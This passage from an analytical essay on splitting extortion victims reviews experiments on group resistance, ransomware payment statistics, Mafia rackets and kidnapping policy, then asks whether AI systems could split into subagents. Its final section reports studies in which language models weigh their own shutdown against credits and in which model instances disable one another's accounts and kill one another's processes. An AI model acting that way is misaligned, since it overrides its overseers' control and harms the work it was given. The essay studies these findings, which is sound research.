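|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 93% | 75% | 7% | 15% |
| Eight rounds | 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| Random number of rounds | 88% | 53% | 10% | 27% |
| All 50 rounds | 67% | 44% | 14% | 22% |

Taking from one player is more profitable for the leader than leaving both alone if the two players defeat fewer than a quarter of the attempts. On these averages, this was true in seven of the eight conditions. The same people who usually resisted together when the leader attacked them both seldom did so once the leader gave one of them a reason to stay out. This strongly supports the view that splitting exposes victims to a threatener who can treat them differently.

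Messages did little unless the favoured player promised to resist. The favoured player and the victim never resisted together in the 461 cases where neither promised to. They did so in about 2 percent of cases when only the victim promised, 19 percent when only the favoured player did, and 59 percent when both did. Everyone already knows that the victim wants help, so the useful information is whether the favoured player will give it. In groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, messages raised joint resistance in the first round from 25 to 81 percent.

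Messages also helped when the players sent them before the leader decided what to do. In one-shot games, leaders left both players alone 7 percent of the time without messages and 25 to 37 percent with them, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's decision. But leaders who could read the messages used them to decide whom to target.

Staying in the same group helped players less than one might expect, because it also let the leader punish anyone who had helped a victim. Among the eight-round games in which the leader took something in at least six rounds, there were nine in which only the favoured player resisted the leader's first attempt to divide the players. In eight of those nine, the leader then turned on that player. When both players had resisted the first attempt, the leader turned on the favoured player in 10 of 13 games. The favoured players seem to have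 understood the risk. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, the share of favoured players who resisted rose from 13 to 30 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent. As with Alice's ten, refusers protected the group better when the threatener couldn't recognise them.

Players who took the risk of resisting could still benefit. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried to divide the players at first but left them alone in at least half of the rounds, including the last. The favoured player had resisted in 26 of those games. Groups resisted jointly more often early on than later, partly because successful groups no longer faced attacks and unsuccessful ones had given up.

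Communication can also reduce theft within a group. In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016), players could steal from one another or pay for collective protection. Most stole far less when they could exchange messages. But the potential thieves in that game took part in the conversation and could agree to stop, whereas Alice's victims can only talk to one another about how to respond to her.

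### Buying one customer's cooperation

A second group of experiments comes from competition law. A seller wants to keep out a cheaper rival, who will enter the market only if both of two buyers are free to buy from it. The seller offers each buyer money for a promise to buy from nobody else. Wohlschlegel, in *Exclusive dealing and market foreclosure*, describes this as sharing monopoly profits with the buyers while threatening to charge monopoly prices to anyone who refuses. As in the two-price takeover offer, the harm comes when too many people give in, so buyers have to worry that their refusal won't prevent it.

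Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, ran this game with 198 students in Copenhagen, who each played 20 rounds in groups of three. If both buyers refuse, each gets 500 points and the seller gets 50. If either signs, each buyer gets 165 points plus any payment they have accepted, and the seller gets 500 minus those payments. A single person in both buyers' positions would get 1,000 points by refusing. The seller could offer that person at most 450 points without ending up with less than the 50 from a refusal. Signing would therefore give that person at most 780 points, so they would always refuse.

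A buyer on their own needs at least 335 points to be sure of not losing by signing. The seller can't afford to pay that to both buyers, but can pay it to one and nothing to the other. In theory, the seller does even better by approaching the buyers in turn. The first buyer should then sign for a single point, knowing that the seller will buy the second one's signature if necessary.

| How the seller makes offers | Rival kept out | Cost to the seller when this works | Seller's average profit | Buyers' average profit together |
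|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers, made at once | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Unequal offers, made at once | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| In turn, second buyer sees the first offer | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

Being able to make unequal offers did not significantly help the seller unless the offers also came one at a time. Sellers who used the textbook method of paying one buyer more than 335 earned 119 points on average. Those who made other pairs of offers earned 183, mostly by offering both buyers moderate sums and benefiting when the buyers didn't trust each other to refuse. Buyers were therefore vulnerable even to simple offers, but considerably more so when the seller approached them separately.

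Approaching buyers in turn cost sellers far more than theory predicts. First buyers almost never signed for 35 points or less, and sellers offered them more than 180 on average. Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which people regularly turn down small offers. When the first buyer refused and the seller then offered the second more than 335 points, the second buyer still refused at least a quarter of the time, although signing would have earned them slightly more.

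Alice's priority list leaves each person only $1 better off for paying, so if her victims were like these buyers, many would refuse and she would have to ask for much less. She could still collect more than she would from Bob. The behaviour of the students, like that of the players in Chassang and colleagues' experiments, suggests that people on a list don't simply conclude that resistance is hopeless and give up.

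Groups that have held out before may also be harder to divide. In an earlier set of sessions, Boone and colleagues had everyone play the version with equal offers before the version in which the seller could discriminate. Approaching the buyers in turn then raised the seller's success rate only if the first offer was secret. The researchers suggest that buyers who had done well under equal offers came to expect similar results and kept cooperating.

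Letting buyers talk to each other changes which tactic the seller needs. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that when the seller had to treat both buyers alike, communication reduced the seller's success and led to more generous offers. When the seller could discriminate, communication led sellers to make more divide-and-conquer offers, which succeeded more often than equal offers. Buyers who can talk are hard to trick into giving in together, so the seller has more reason to buy one of them off.

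The evidence on secret offers is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy made it harder for the seller to shut out the rival profitably. Boone and colleagues found that sellers who made secret offers to both buyers at once shut out the rival about as often as with public offers, and paid less than when both buyers got the same offer. Hiding one victim's terms from another may therefore not help the victims much.

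*An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) varied the number of buyers and required the seller to make them all the same offer. Group size had no significant effect on how often groups held out. The seller succeeded less often when a larger fraction of the buyers had to sign, and when the buyers could talk to each other. These results offer some support for splitting when a threatener needs most of the group to cooperate, but not for the idea that adding members is enough to protect the group.

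An outsider with an interest in the result can also help a group hold together. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth player to play the rival, who earned money only if both buyers refused. When the rival could send the buyers messages, the buyers were more likely to refuse together. A security company that wants the shopkeepers' business could similarly help them refuse together when a gang tries to make them give in one by one.

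Landeo and Spier also found that buyers signed more often when offers came from a human seller than when they came from a computer. Landeo (2012), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, suggests that a human seller may arouse feelings of fairness and reciprocity, so that buyers return what looks like a favour. It is unclear whether this carries over to extortion. A bribe to stay out of someone else's trouble may look like a favour, but a demand for money probably makes people angry.

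### Paying together to avoid a loss

The closest laboratory test of a joint demand is a game about climate change that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. As Inter Press Service describes it, six players start with €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep the money they didn't contribute. Otherwise there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose that money too.

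Suppose each player must pay either €20, an equal share of the target, or nothing. Someone who pays keeps €20 if the other five also pay. If they don't, the payer has a one in ten chance of keeping €20, which is worth €2 on average. Someone who pays nothing makes the group fail and keeps €4 on average. Paying therefore leaves a player with more on average if the chance that all the others pay is above one in nine. A single owner of all €240 would also pay the €120 target, because she would keep €120 instead of an average of €24.

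Only five of the ten groups reached the target, and those only barely. This supports the case that a group will often fail to meet a joint demand that a single victim would pay. Fear of paying in vain can explain only part of the failure, since €20 paid in vain costs a player just €2 on average. Players could also pay less than their share and hope that others would make up the difference. Players in Bolle and Spiller's stag hunts did not have this option, and they cooperated more often than theory predicted. Alice might therefore do better to demand a fixed sum from each named person than to ask the group for a total.

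A group can pay a lot and still fall short of the demand. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports results from a later run with three kinds of reward for reaching the €120 target. Under one, seven out of ten groups succeeded and the average group paid €108. Under another, four out of ten succeeded and the average was €83. An extortionist who kept every payment would have received 90 percent of the demand from the first set of groups and 69 percent from the second, yet three of the first ten groups and six of the second would have been in danger of losing the rest of their money. Alice's ten face the same problem when some of them pay and she presses the button anyway.

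In the third version, the reward was the planting of oak trees, which mainly benefits people in the future. None of the eleven groups reached the target, and they paid only €57 on average. People seem much less willing to pay for something that others will enjoy. Threatening a distant cause that all members of a group care about a little may therefore bring in less than threatening their own money, although this experiment offered a reward and didn't test such threats.

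Unequal wealth makes it harder for a group to reach the target, but announcing intended contributions makes it easier. In games with both features, the groups that succeeded agreed on what was fair and evened out their members' wealth, while the groups that failed often disagreed about what was fair. Larger groups that elect representatives to contribute for them tend to choose selfish players, much as Schelling's bargainer might prefer to send someone tougher than himself.

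Whether communication helps or hurts a threatener therefore depends on the kind of game. Cason and Mui's players used it to resist, while the players in the climate game used it to pay. In both games, it helped the players do what was best for the group given the situation they were in.

### From student groups to real victims

These experiments can show that a particular rule matters. When Cason and Mui hid the identity of those who had resisted, resistance increased. Little else about the game changed, so the increase probably occurred because leaders could no longer single people out. Field studies rarely allow such a clear comparison, because gangs and prosecutors don't choose their tactics at random.

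The exact percentages are much less informative, because Cason and Mui's sessions varied widely even under identical rules. In the sessions with messages and groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, leaders tried to take something 10 percent of the time in one session and 94 percent of the time in another. A group's success seems to depend heavily on who is in it and how the first few rounds go.

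Using students may not be a serious problem, since Landeo cites evidence that undergraduates behave much like other people in experiments with abstract instructions. Landeo also cites evidence that raising the stakes has mixed effects. But those findings concern ordinary experimental payments. Boone and colleagues' students earned about €19 on average, and Cason and Mui's American students typically took home between $25 and $40. Nobody could lose their savings or get hurt. The instructions also avoided emotional language, so Cason and Mui's leaders chose an "earnings square" and the others chose X or Y. Real victims may be more frightened, which should make them more willing to pay, or angrier, which should make them more willing to resist.

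Most real victims also have less practice. Students who play 50 rounds can learn whom to trust and what the leader will do, whereas a company that receives a ransom demand may never have received one before. Players also have only two or three people to watch, so they can follow what everybody else is doing. Smith found no effect of group size within the range she tested, but we can't infer from that how a thousand strangers would behave.

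A bigger difference between these games and extortion is what happens after a refusal. The leader's taking succeeds automatically unless both players resist, the seller's prices follow from the contracts, and chance decides whether the climate players lose their money. Nobody has to decide whether to spend $500 on pressing a button after the victims have refused. The climate players also can't discourage future threats by refusing, because the risk comes from a computer-generated climate and not from someone who wants their money. The games are therefore better evidence about whether victims can act together than about whether a threatener would back down or stay away.

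The experimenters also decided who would be threatened and how, but outside the laboratory an extortionist can choose both. An extortionist who had watched Cason and Mui's sessions would avoid the group in which leaders rarely tried to take anything and target one that had already given in.

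## Ransomware, protection rackets and kidnapping

Outside the laboratory, extortionists with many victims mostly make separate demands. A ransomware gang sets a price for each company, a Mafia family collects from each shop, and kidnappers bargain over each hostage. Real cases therefore provide plenty of evidence about separate demands but very little about joint ones.

Much of this evidence comes from comparing victims who paid with victims who refused, and the two groups differ from the start. A company with working backups loses less by refusing than one without, so it is more likely to refuse. If refusers do well, that may be because only victims with little to lose refused.

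### One break-in, hundreds of demands

Ransomware gangs used to lock a victim's files and sell the key. Many now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some only copy them. All three methods fit the suggestion in Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* that ransomware gangs threaten agents separately with impunity. Carrying out the threat takes almost no effort, because the gang only has to withhold a key or upload some files. Its victims can seldom retaliate, because the gang is anonymous and often in another country.

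A gang called CL0P has used the same method in five campaigns since 2021. It buys knowledge of a secret flaw in software that many organisations use to store or transfer files, copies data from as many of them as it can, and then extorts each one separately. The table gives estimates for the first four campaigns from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). Coveware advises victims of extortion, and its estimates rely on cases it handled. The last column is the product of the two before it.

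| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | about 25% | at least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |

The share of victims that paid fell by 90% between the first campaign and the third, but the third probably had more payers because CL0P reached many more organisations, all through a single flaw. The flaw in Accellion's software reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the campaign that used it earned tens of millions. Dividing wealth among many victims offers little protection when attacking a thousand of them costs about as much as attacking one.

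By the fourth campaign, however, almost nobody was paying, perhaps because the stolen Cleo data was not very sensitive. But in the fifth campaign, in 2025, CL0P took sensitive data from users of an Oracle business program, and most of them could not work out what had been taken. These victims still paid less often than those of almost any earlier campaign.

Coveware attributes the change to victims learning that a payment does not release a company from its legal duty to report the theft, does little to prevent lawsuits, and may not even get the data deleted. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that victims had paid LockBit to delete.

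Victims of data theft refuse to pay largely because paying is no longer worth the money, so their refusals do not necessarily show that they have overcome the temptation to free-ride on one another's resistance. They could each conclude that paying was not worth it without talking to one another, since many of them consult the same few lawyers and response firms.

### What one payment does to other victims

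Victims whose files are locked have more to gain by paying, and their payments help fund attacks on others. The UK government's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* describes a common arrangement in which one group supplies malicious software to other criminals for a share of each ransom, so a company that pays one attacker also funds a supplier whose software other attackers will use. Coveware says each payment avoided deprives attackers of "oxygen", in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

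Suppose a company can prevent $1 million of damage by paying $400,000, and the payment leads to further attacks that cost other companies $2 million. The company gains $600,000 by paying, but a single owner of all the companies would refuse.

Refusing can be very expensive. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* describes attacks on two casino companies within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million. The other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. Executives still cite this comparison as a reason to pay. The attackers may have done more damage to one company than to the other before either decided, so the comparison doesn't show that paying saved $85 million. But even if refusing cost only half that much more, few companies would do it for the benefit of strangers.

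Gangs may also make examples of some victims who refuse to pay. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) report that, according to police officers, criminals sometimes choose whose data to publish, and that they can build a reputation for attacking prominent victims by publishing only large organisations' data. This resembles Armstrong's threatener, who punishes one victim to impress the rest.

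### How many victims pay

Several companies publish the share of ransomware victims who pay, and their figures differ because they count different victims. Among Coveware's cases, the yearly average fell from 77 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2025. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives a record low of 19 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and 15 percent for victims who only had data stolen. Veeam, which owns Coveware, says these cases are not a representative sample.

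The payment rate rose slightly in the third quarter, to just over 20 percent of cases, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The median payment was $400,000 and the average was $1,025,278. In the previous quarter, the median was $150,000 and the average was $1,880,612. That average was high mostly because a few victims, including law firms, paid very large sums to keep stolen records private.

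GuidePoint, another firm that negotiates for victims, had 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026. Just under 21 percent of those clients paid, down from 50 percent a year before. Hinton (2026) notes in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that this means only about six clients paid. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000 over the same period. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found a payment rate of 28.8 percent for 2025 and a median payment of nearly $60,000, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

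Surveys find much higher payment rates. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) surveyed 2,158 IT leaders in 17 countries. Of the organisations whose data was encrypted, 48 percent paid, and Sophos puts the figure for state and local governments at 72 percent. Victims who need a key to reopen their files have more reason to pay than victims of data theft alone, who make up many of Coveware's cases. Coveware also usually advises its clients not to pay.

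More refusals have not brought fewer attacks so far. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. GuidePoint counted 2,760, also a record. Such counts rely heavily on the websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs mostly name those who haven't paid. If the share of victims who refuse to pay rose from 70 to 80 percent, the lists would grow by about 14 percent without any more attacks, but that is too little to explain a long rise.

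Ransomware attacks can stay profitable even if four out of five victims refuse to pay. At Coveware's average payment and a payment rate of 20 percent, each attack brings in about $205,000 on average, and attacking most victims probably costs much less than that. The share of victims who must refuse in order to stop extortion depends on those costs. Chainalysis found that total ransom income hardly changed in 2025, because higher payments made up for the lower payment rate.

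### What negotiations reveal

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examines 481 attacks on organisations, drawn from the records of the Dutch police and a response firm, and 237 negotiation transcripts from around the world. Victims who could fully restore their files from backups paid far less often. This is the clearest sign that the victims who refuse to pay are partly those best able to refuse. Attributing their smaller losses to refusal would therefore mistake the value of backups for the effect of refusing.

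The transcripts can be misread in a similar way. Victims were more likely to pay after a high first demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to selection, so it doesn't show that gangs should ask for more. Gangs bother to negotiate with richer victims, and victims who negotiate long enough to receive a discount already have strong reasons to pay. After the researchers controlled for the length of the exchange, the size of the discount made no difference.

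They also found little sign that gangs regularly demanded more money after being paid. Further bargaining followed payment in 7.6 percent of cases. Among the victims who paid, 2.5 percent never received a key and another 6.7 percent received one that came late or did not fully work. These results are more encouraging for victims who pay than Coveware's warnings, but the attacks took place between 2019 and 2023, and a victim can test a key much more easily than a promise to delete data.

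Gangs exploit that uncertainty. In the earlier study of 452 attacks, Meurs and colleagues found cases in which criminals claimed to have stolen data but probably hadn't. They estimate that 37.5 percent of victims paid when there had been a theft, compared with 28.9 percent when there had not. But proof of a theft can also weaken the threat. One victim received a list of the stolen files, saw that they were unimportant and refused to pay. The gang then published them.

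### Bans on paying

If each victim's payment harms the others, a government can try to stop all of them from paying. On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets by removing the prospect of profit. Parliament still has to pass the ban as part of the National Security Bill.

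Other companies may still pay. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a second report after 28 days. The government has dropped an earlier plan to make victims outside the ban announce a payment beforehand so that officials could block it (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that stop their public bodies from paying ransoms, although the press release describes the later ban as the first of its kind. In 2023 dozens of governments in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative also pledged that their own institutions would not pay. These pledges by central governments leave most victims free to decide whether to pay.

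A ban solves the free-rider problem among the organisations it covers, and gives their managers a reason to refuse when a gang demands money. But it deters attacks only if it affects which victims the attackers choose. The government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure, and a spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how attackers would know who was barred from paying. Anyone can recognise a hospital or a school, but many gangs break in wherever they find a weakness and identify the victim afterwards.

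If gangs do learn to avoid the organisations banned from paying, they may attack others instead. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that private companies could become more of a target. The ban would then protect hospitals without reducing extortion, much as payers remain exposed when Alice can recognise the refusers.

Patients and pupils would also suffer much of the harm when victims refuse to pay. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025). Paying would not necessarily have restored the service quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* reports that the security minister said in 2025 that the ban would have exemptions for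 national security. An exemption limits the damage in an emergency, but gangs can also learn from it how severe a threat has to be before payment is allowed.

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends partly on how many victims would have paid. Suppose refusing costs an organisation five times as much as paying. If every victim would otherwise pay, a ban has to prevent more than 80 percent of attacks to leave organisations better off. If only a fifth would pay, preventing just over 16 percent is enough. But a ban can deter less in that case, because the gangs were earning less to begin with. The 16 percent figure is also too low if, as is likely, the fifth who pay are those with the most to lose by refusing.

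### A simulated protection racket

*The Addio Pizzo movement* (Elsenbroich, 2016) reports that until 1992 the Italian state often fined business owners who paid the Mafia protection money. The fines achieved little, partly because people feared the Mafia more than the state. Since then, the state has offered protection, relocation and compensation to those who resist.

The sociologist Corinna Elsenbroich studies rackets with computer simulations. *Simulating Extortees* (Elsenbroich 2014) describes payment as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, much like the one Baumann sees in defences against extortion. Each owner is better off paying, but the extorters would probably stop if nobody paid.

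In the basic model, owners refuse when

chance of punishment × attitude to risk × damage < payment.

The attitude to risk is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from owner to owner. The owner's estimate of the chance of punishment jumps to 1 when the owner sees a punishment nearby and falls by 0.01 in every round without one. For a payment of $100 and damage of $1,000, an owner with the highest attitude to risk keeps paying for 90 rounds after seeing a single punishment, and an owner with half that value pays for 80. A few punishments can therefore keep a whole district paying, and the simulation produces the widespread payment and rare violence that real rackets show.

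Owners who can see farther resist less, because each punishment frightens more of them. In Elsenbroich's account of the basic model, a racket can take hold only if potential victims learn about the punishments. Adding mafiosi also reduces resistance sharply, since they benefit from one another's reputation. Adding fakers, who demand money but never punish, leads more owners to refuse and the real mafiosi to punish more often. According to the summary of Smith and Varese's theory in Mind Hacks' *Simulating the Mafia* (2008), this can continue indefinitely, because punishment restores the fear that makes faking profitable.

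Elsenbroich then added owners who think as members of a group and compare the possible damage with the whole group's payments instead of their own. At the prices above, ten such owners would compare $1,000 of damage with $1,000 of payments and would nearly always refuse. If the damage were $50,000, ten cautious owners would keep paying until they thought the chance of punishment was below 2 percent, while a group of more than 500 would refuse at once. Elsenbroich finds that groups have to be quite large to make a difference.

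This rule compares the damage to one owner with the savings of all the owners. That makes sense if the extorter can punish only one of them, as when Alice could press her button only once. If the extorter can burn down every shop, the group's losses grow with its size as fast as its payments do, so a larger group has no advantage.

Even with this generous rule, group-minded owners had little effect on a racket whose extorters were all real mafiosi. As the share of group-minded owners rose from none to all, punishments rose from 27 to 55. In mixed populations, owners who thought only of themselves did better, because they paid and left the risk to the others. Group-minded owners hurt the racket only when some of the extorters were fakers. Resistance then started earlier and was steadier, though punishments still rose from 5 to 20.

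In *The Addio Pizzo movement*, Elsenbroich also models police work and owners who become bolder when they see neighbours refuse to pay. She concludes that an established racket is hard to undermine unless civic resistance is combined with law enforcement. The amounts in the model are invented, so it can show how these influences might interact but not how much policing a real city would need.

### Organised refusal in Sicily

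In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, announced in an open letter in a newspaper that he would not pay the Mafia. Other business owners gave him little support, and the Mafia murdered him that August. He was the easiest kind of refuser to punish because he was publicly known and had few allies.

Addiopizzo ("goodbye, protection money") tries to ensure that business owners who refuse to pay the Mafia don't have to do so alone. Seven students founded it in 2004 by covering Palermo with stickers that read, in effect, that a people who pay protection money have no dignity. By the time of Elsenbroich's 2016 article, about 1,000 businesses had joined and 12,000 consumers had declared their support. Owners promise not to pay, and a committee examines their finances before accepting them. They can then display a sticker that shows customers and the Mafia that they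 do not pay.

The examination makes it harder for a secret payer to pass as a refuser. Customers who prefer certified shops give owners a private reward for resisting. Addiopizzo also helps members report threats and takes part in trials, which makes punishing a member riskier. State compensation works like the mutual fund that would let the first of Alice's victims refuse. These measures make refusing more attractive to each owner, so the movement does not have to rely on self-sacrifice.

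It is less clear whether members suffer fewer attacks. Some former mafiosi have reportedly told investigators that they avoided shops with the sticker because those shops caused trouble. But in 2007 arsonists destroyed the warehouse of one member, Rodolfo Guajana, who reopened with public help. A low rate of attacks on members would not prove that joining protects them, because owners may be more willing to join if the local Mafia is already weak or has never approached them, and the committee rejects those who are still paying.

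The available figures on victims in general have a similar bias. Elsenbroich cites a study of Sicilian extortion cases in which 27 percent of victims resisted, but also reports that about 80 percent of businesses still paid. Both figures can be right, because refusals are more likely than quiet payments to end in a police report. In the same cases, 63 percent of the threats against property led to damage, mostly by fire. That figure may overstate the danger to an ordinary refuser for the same reason.

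If the 80 percent is accurate, Addiopizzo has not made the racket collapse. It may have reduced what the Mafia collects from Addiopizzo's members and shifted extortion to other shops. Sicily also had more arrests, better laws and growing public anger at the Mafia over the same period, so nobody can credit the movement alone with the Mafia's decline.

### Kidnapping and the policies of other countries

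Kidnappers also make separate demands, but the hostage is often not the one who decides whether to pay. A government that refuses protects its reputation, while the hostage suffers the consequences. Most families, by contrast, would pay to save a relative even if the ransom funded another abduction.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates how much concessions encourage further kidnappings by comparing three groups of countries that differed in how often they made them. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26 to 57 percent.

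These effects are large, but terrorists do not succeed at random. A group that controls territory can hide hostages for longer, get better terms and carry out more abductions, even if payments do not encourage them. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences between groups, but probably not all.

A 2017 study of national policies by the think tank New America found no clear link between refusing ransom and having fewer citizens abducted. In its data, jihadist groups had released 81 percent of the hostages from the European Union, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. Several European governments pay or allow ransoms, while the United States refuses to make concessions. But American hostages also differed in that their country was fighting many of the groups that held them.

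The two studies need not contradict each other, because payments may increase kidnapping overall without making citizens of paying countries more likely targets. Suppose an abduction costs $200,000 and a ransom brings $2 million. Taking any foreigner is then profitable if more than one in ten comes from a country that pays. Kidnappers who can't tell nationalities apart will also seize citizens of countries that refuse to pay, and those captives are more useful as a warning than as a source of money. In 2014 the Islamic State released several European hostages, reportedly for ransom, and killed Americans and Britons it had held with them.

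A country that refuses to pay ransoms depends on other countries to refuse too. In 2013 the leaders of the G8 countries rejected ransom payments to terrorists, but several governments reportedly kept paying in secret. A family or government that pays gets its own hostage back, while the next abduction may harm someone from another country.

A 1991 Italian law let the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's relatives so that they could not pay. Kidnappings for ransom became rare, but they had been falling since the late 1970s, and police were also improving. Critics said the law led families to conceal abductions from the police, much as the threat of a fine might lead a company to hide a ransom payment.

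Insurers coordinate payers in a different way. In *Kidnap* (2019), the economist Anja Shortland describes how a small group of insurers at Lloyd's of London tries to keep ransoms low. They provide experienced negotiators and share information so that one generous payment doesn't raise the next ransom. An insurer with many clients bears part of the cost of encouraging kidnappers, as a single Bob would. The insurers make payments smaller and more predictable rather than stopping them, which also helps the kidnapping business continue.

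### One price for everybody

A few cases come closer to a joint demand. In October 2025, hackers who had copied data from dozens of companies' Salesforce accounts offered to leave all of them alone if Salesforce, the software's maker, paid them. Salesforce refused, and the hackers published data from several of the companies. Because the hackers asked one firm to pay for a benefit that would go largely to its customers, we can't tell from its refusal whether a group would have failed to raise the money. The hackers could also go back to making separate demands afterwards.

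Something similar happened to Klue, a market research platform, when a gang called Icarus stole its customers' sales records in June 2026. Coveware says that somebody purportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second group had kept the customers' names and samples of the data, and it threatened to publish everything unless it was paid too. A single payment was supposed to protect many victims, but it left them all exposed. This gives future victims a reason to fear paying for nothing, though the deal failed because the seller was dishonest or careless, not because too few victims paid.

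Piracy provides the best example of a harm that several owners share. Pirates who seize a ship hold the vessel and everyone's cargo together, and each cargo owner would like the others to pay. Under an old rule of maritime law called general average, all the owners contribute to a common rescue in proportion to the value of what they had at risk. In 2009 Somali pirates captured the chemical tanker *Longchamp* and demanded $6 million. The shipowner's negotiators bargained for about seven weeks and paid $1.85 million, which the owners of the ship and cargo then shared under this rule. The owners did not free-ride, because the law had already settled how to divide the payment. None of these cases shows a threatener giving up because too few victims would contribute. Such cases may exist and go unnoticed, since an extortionist who expects a joint demand to fail has no reason to make it.

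## Whether AI systems could split themselves as a defence

Baumann's idea of splitting suits AI systems better than people, because software can copy itself. Software could split in several ways, but some of them would still leave a threatener facing a single victim.

### Copies, budgets and fixed instructions

Suppose Bob is an AI system that manages $10,000. The easiest way for him to split himself is to run ten copies. This adds decision-makers but doesn't divide the money. If all ten copies draw on one account, Alice can threaten the account, and any copy with access can pay her. She will readily believe that the copies exist, but she has no reason to treat them as separate victims. Threatening to delete one copy achieves little, since Bob can start another from the same file.

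Bob could also divide the budget, giving each of ten subagents its own $1,000. Each subagent then has something to lose, unless Bob covers its losses. If he refunds whatever it pays Alice, it has no reason to refuse her. If he refunds only what she destroys, it can refuse safely, as it could with a mutual defence fund. Either way the money comes from Bob, so Alice can bypass the subagents and threaten him directly, demanding $1,000 or she will destroy all ten accounts. As long as he can overrule the subagents or move their money, he is still one victim. Even if he has given up control, Alice can't tell this from seeing ten accounts, and she may assume that someone still controls them all.

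Or Bob could appoint subagents bound to instructions that outsiders can read and he can't change. These subagents may not need a stake of their own, because one instructed to pay at most $50 will refuse a demand for $100 whether or not it minds losing its money. Bob can also make identical subagents act differently by giving each its own limit. But Alice has to be able to check that the subagents follow the published instructions and that Bob has kept no hidden way to pay her.

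### Whether a copy has anything of its own to lose

Even if each copy has its own account, it may care as much about the other copies' money as about its own. A group of such copies is harder to extort with a priority list but easier to extort with a joint demand.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied the question with three language models. Each running instance of a model had a balance of credits, earned more by doing tasks, and paid 10 a round for computing. Perrault and Wilder told each instance that it would never run again if its balance fell below zero. The instance then chose between options that divided credits, and sometimes survival, between itself and another instance.

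OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued another instance's credits as highly as its own when the instructions called that instance its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. Although the descriptions of a continuation and a fork differed only in that one word, Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Ten forks of Sol might therefore share money freely but still give in one by one to a threatener who could shut them down.

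GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued the credits of nearly every other model, related or not, as highly as its own, and accepted shutdown to keep the other model running. When the researchers said they would repeat the scenario many times and score the model's average credits, Sol and GLM became much more selfish. Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models when dividing credits, but also became more willing to let a copy shut down in exchange for credits.

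Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour depends heavily on framing, so these results may not predict what the same models would do elsewhere. This sensitivity is also a problem for Bob. If one word can change how a subagent weighs its own survival, he can't be sure how the subagents he creates will behave, and the wording of Alice's message could affect them when they read it.

Separate interests can also turn the parts against one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes. The researchers ran this 120 times per model.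 With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Subagents that each want to keep their own share of Bob's money might fight over it even when nobody is threatening him.

### Copies that answer alike

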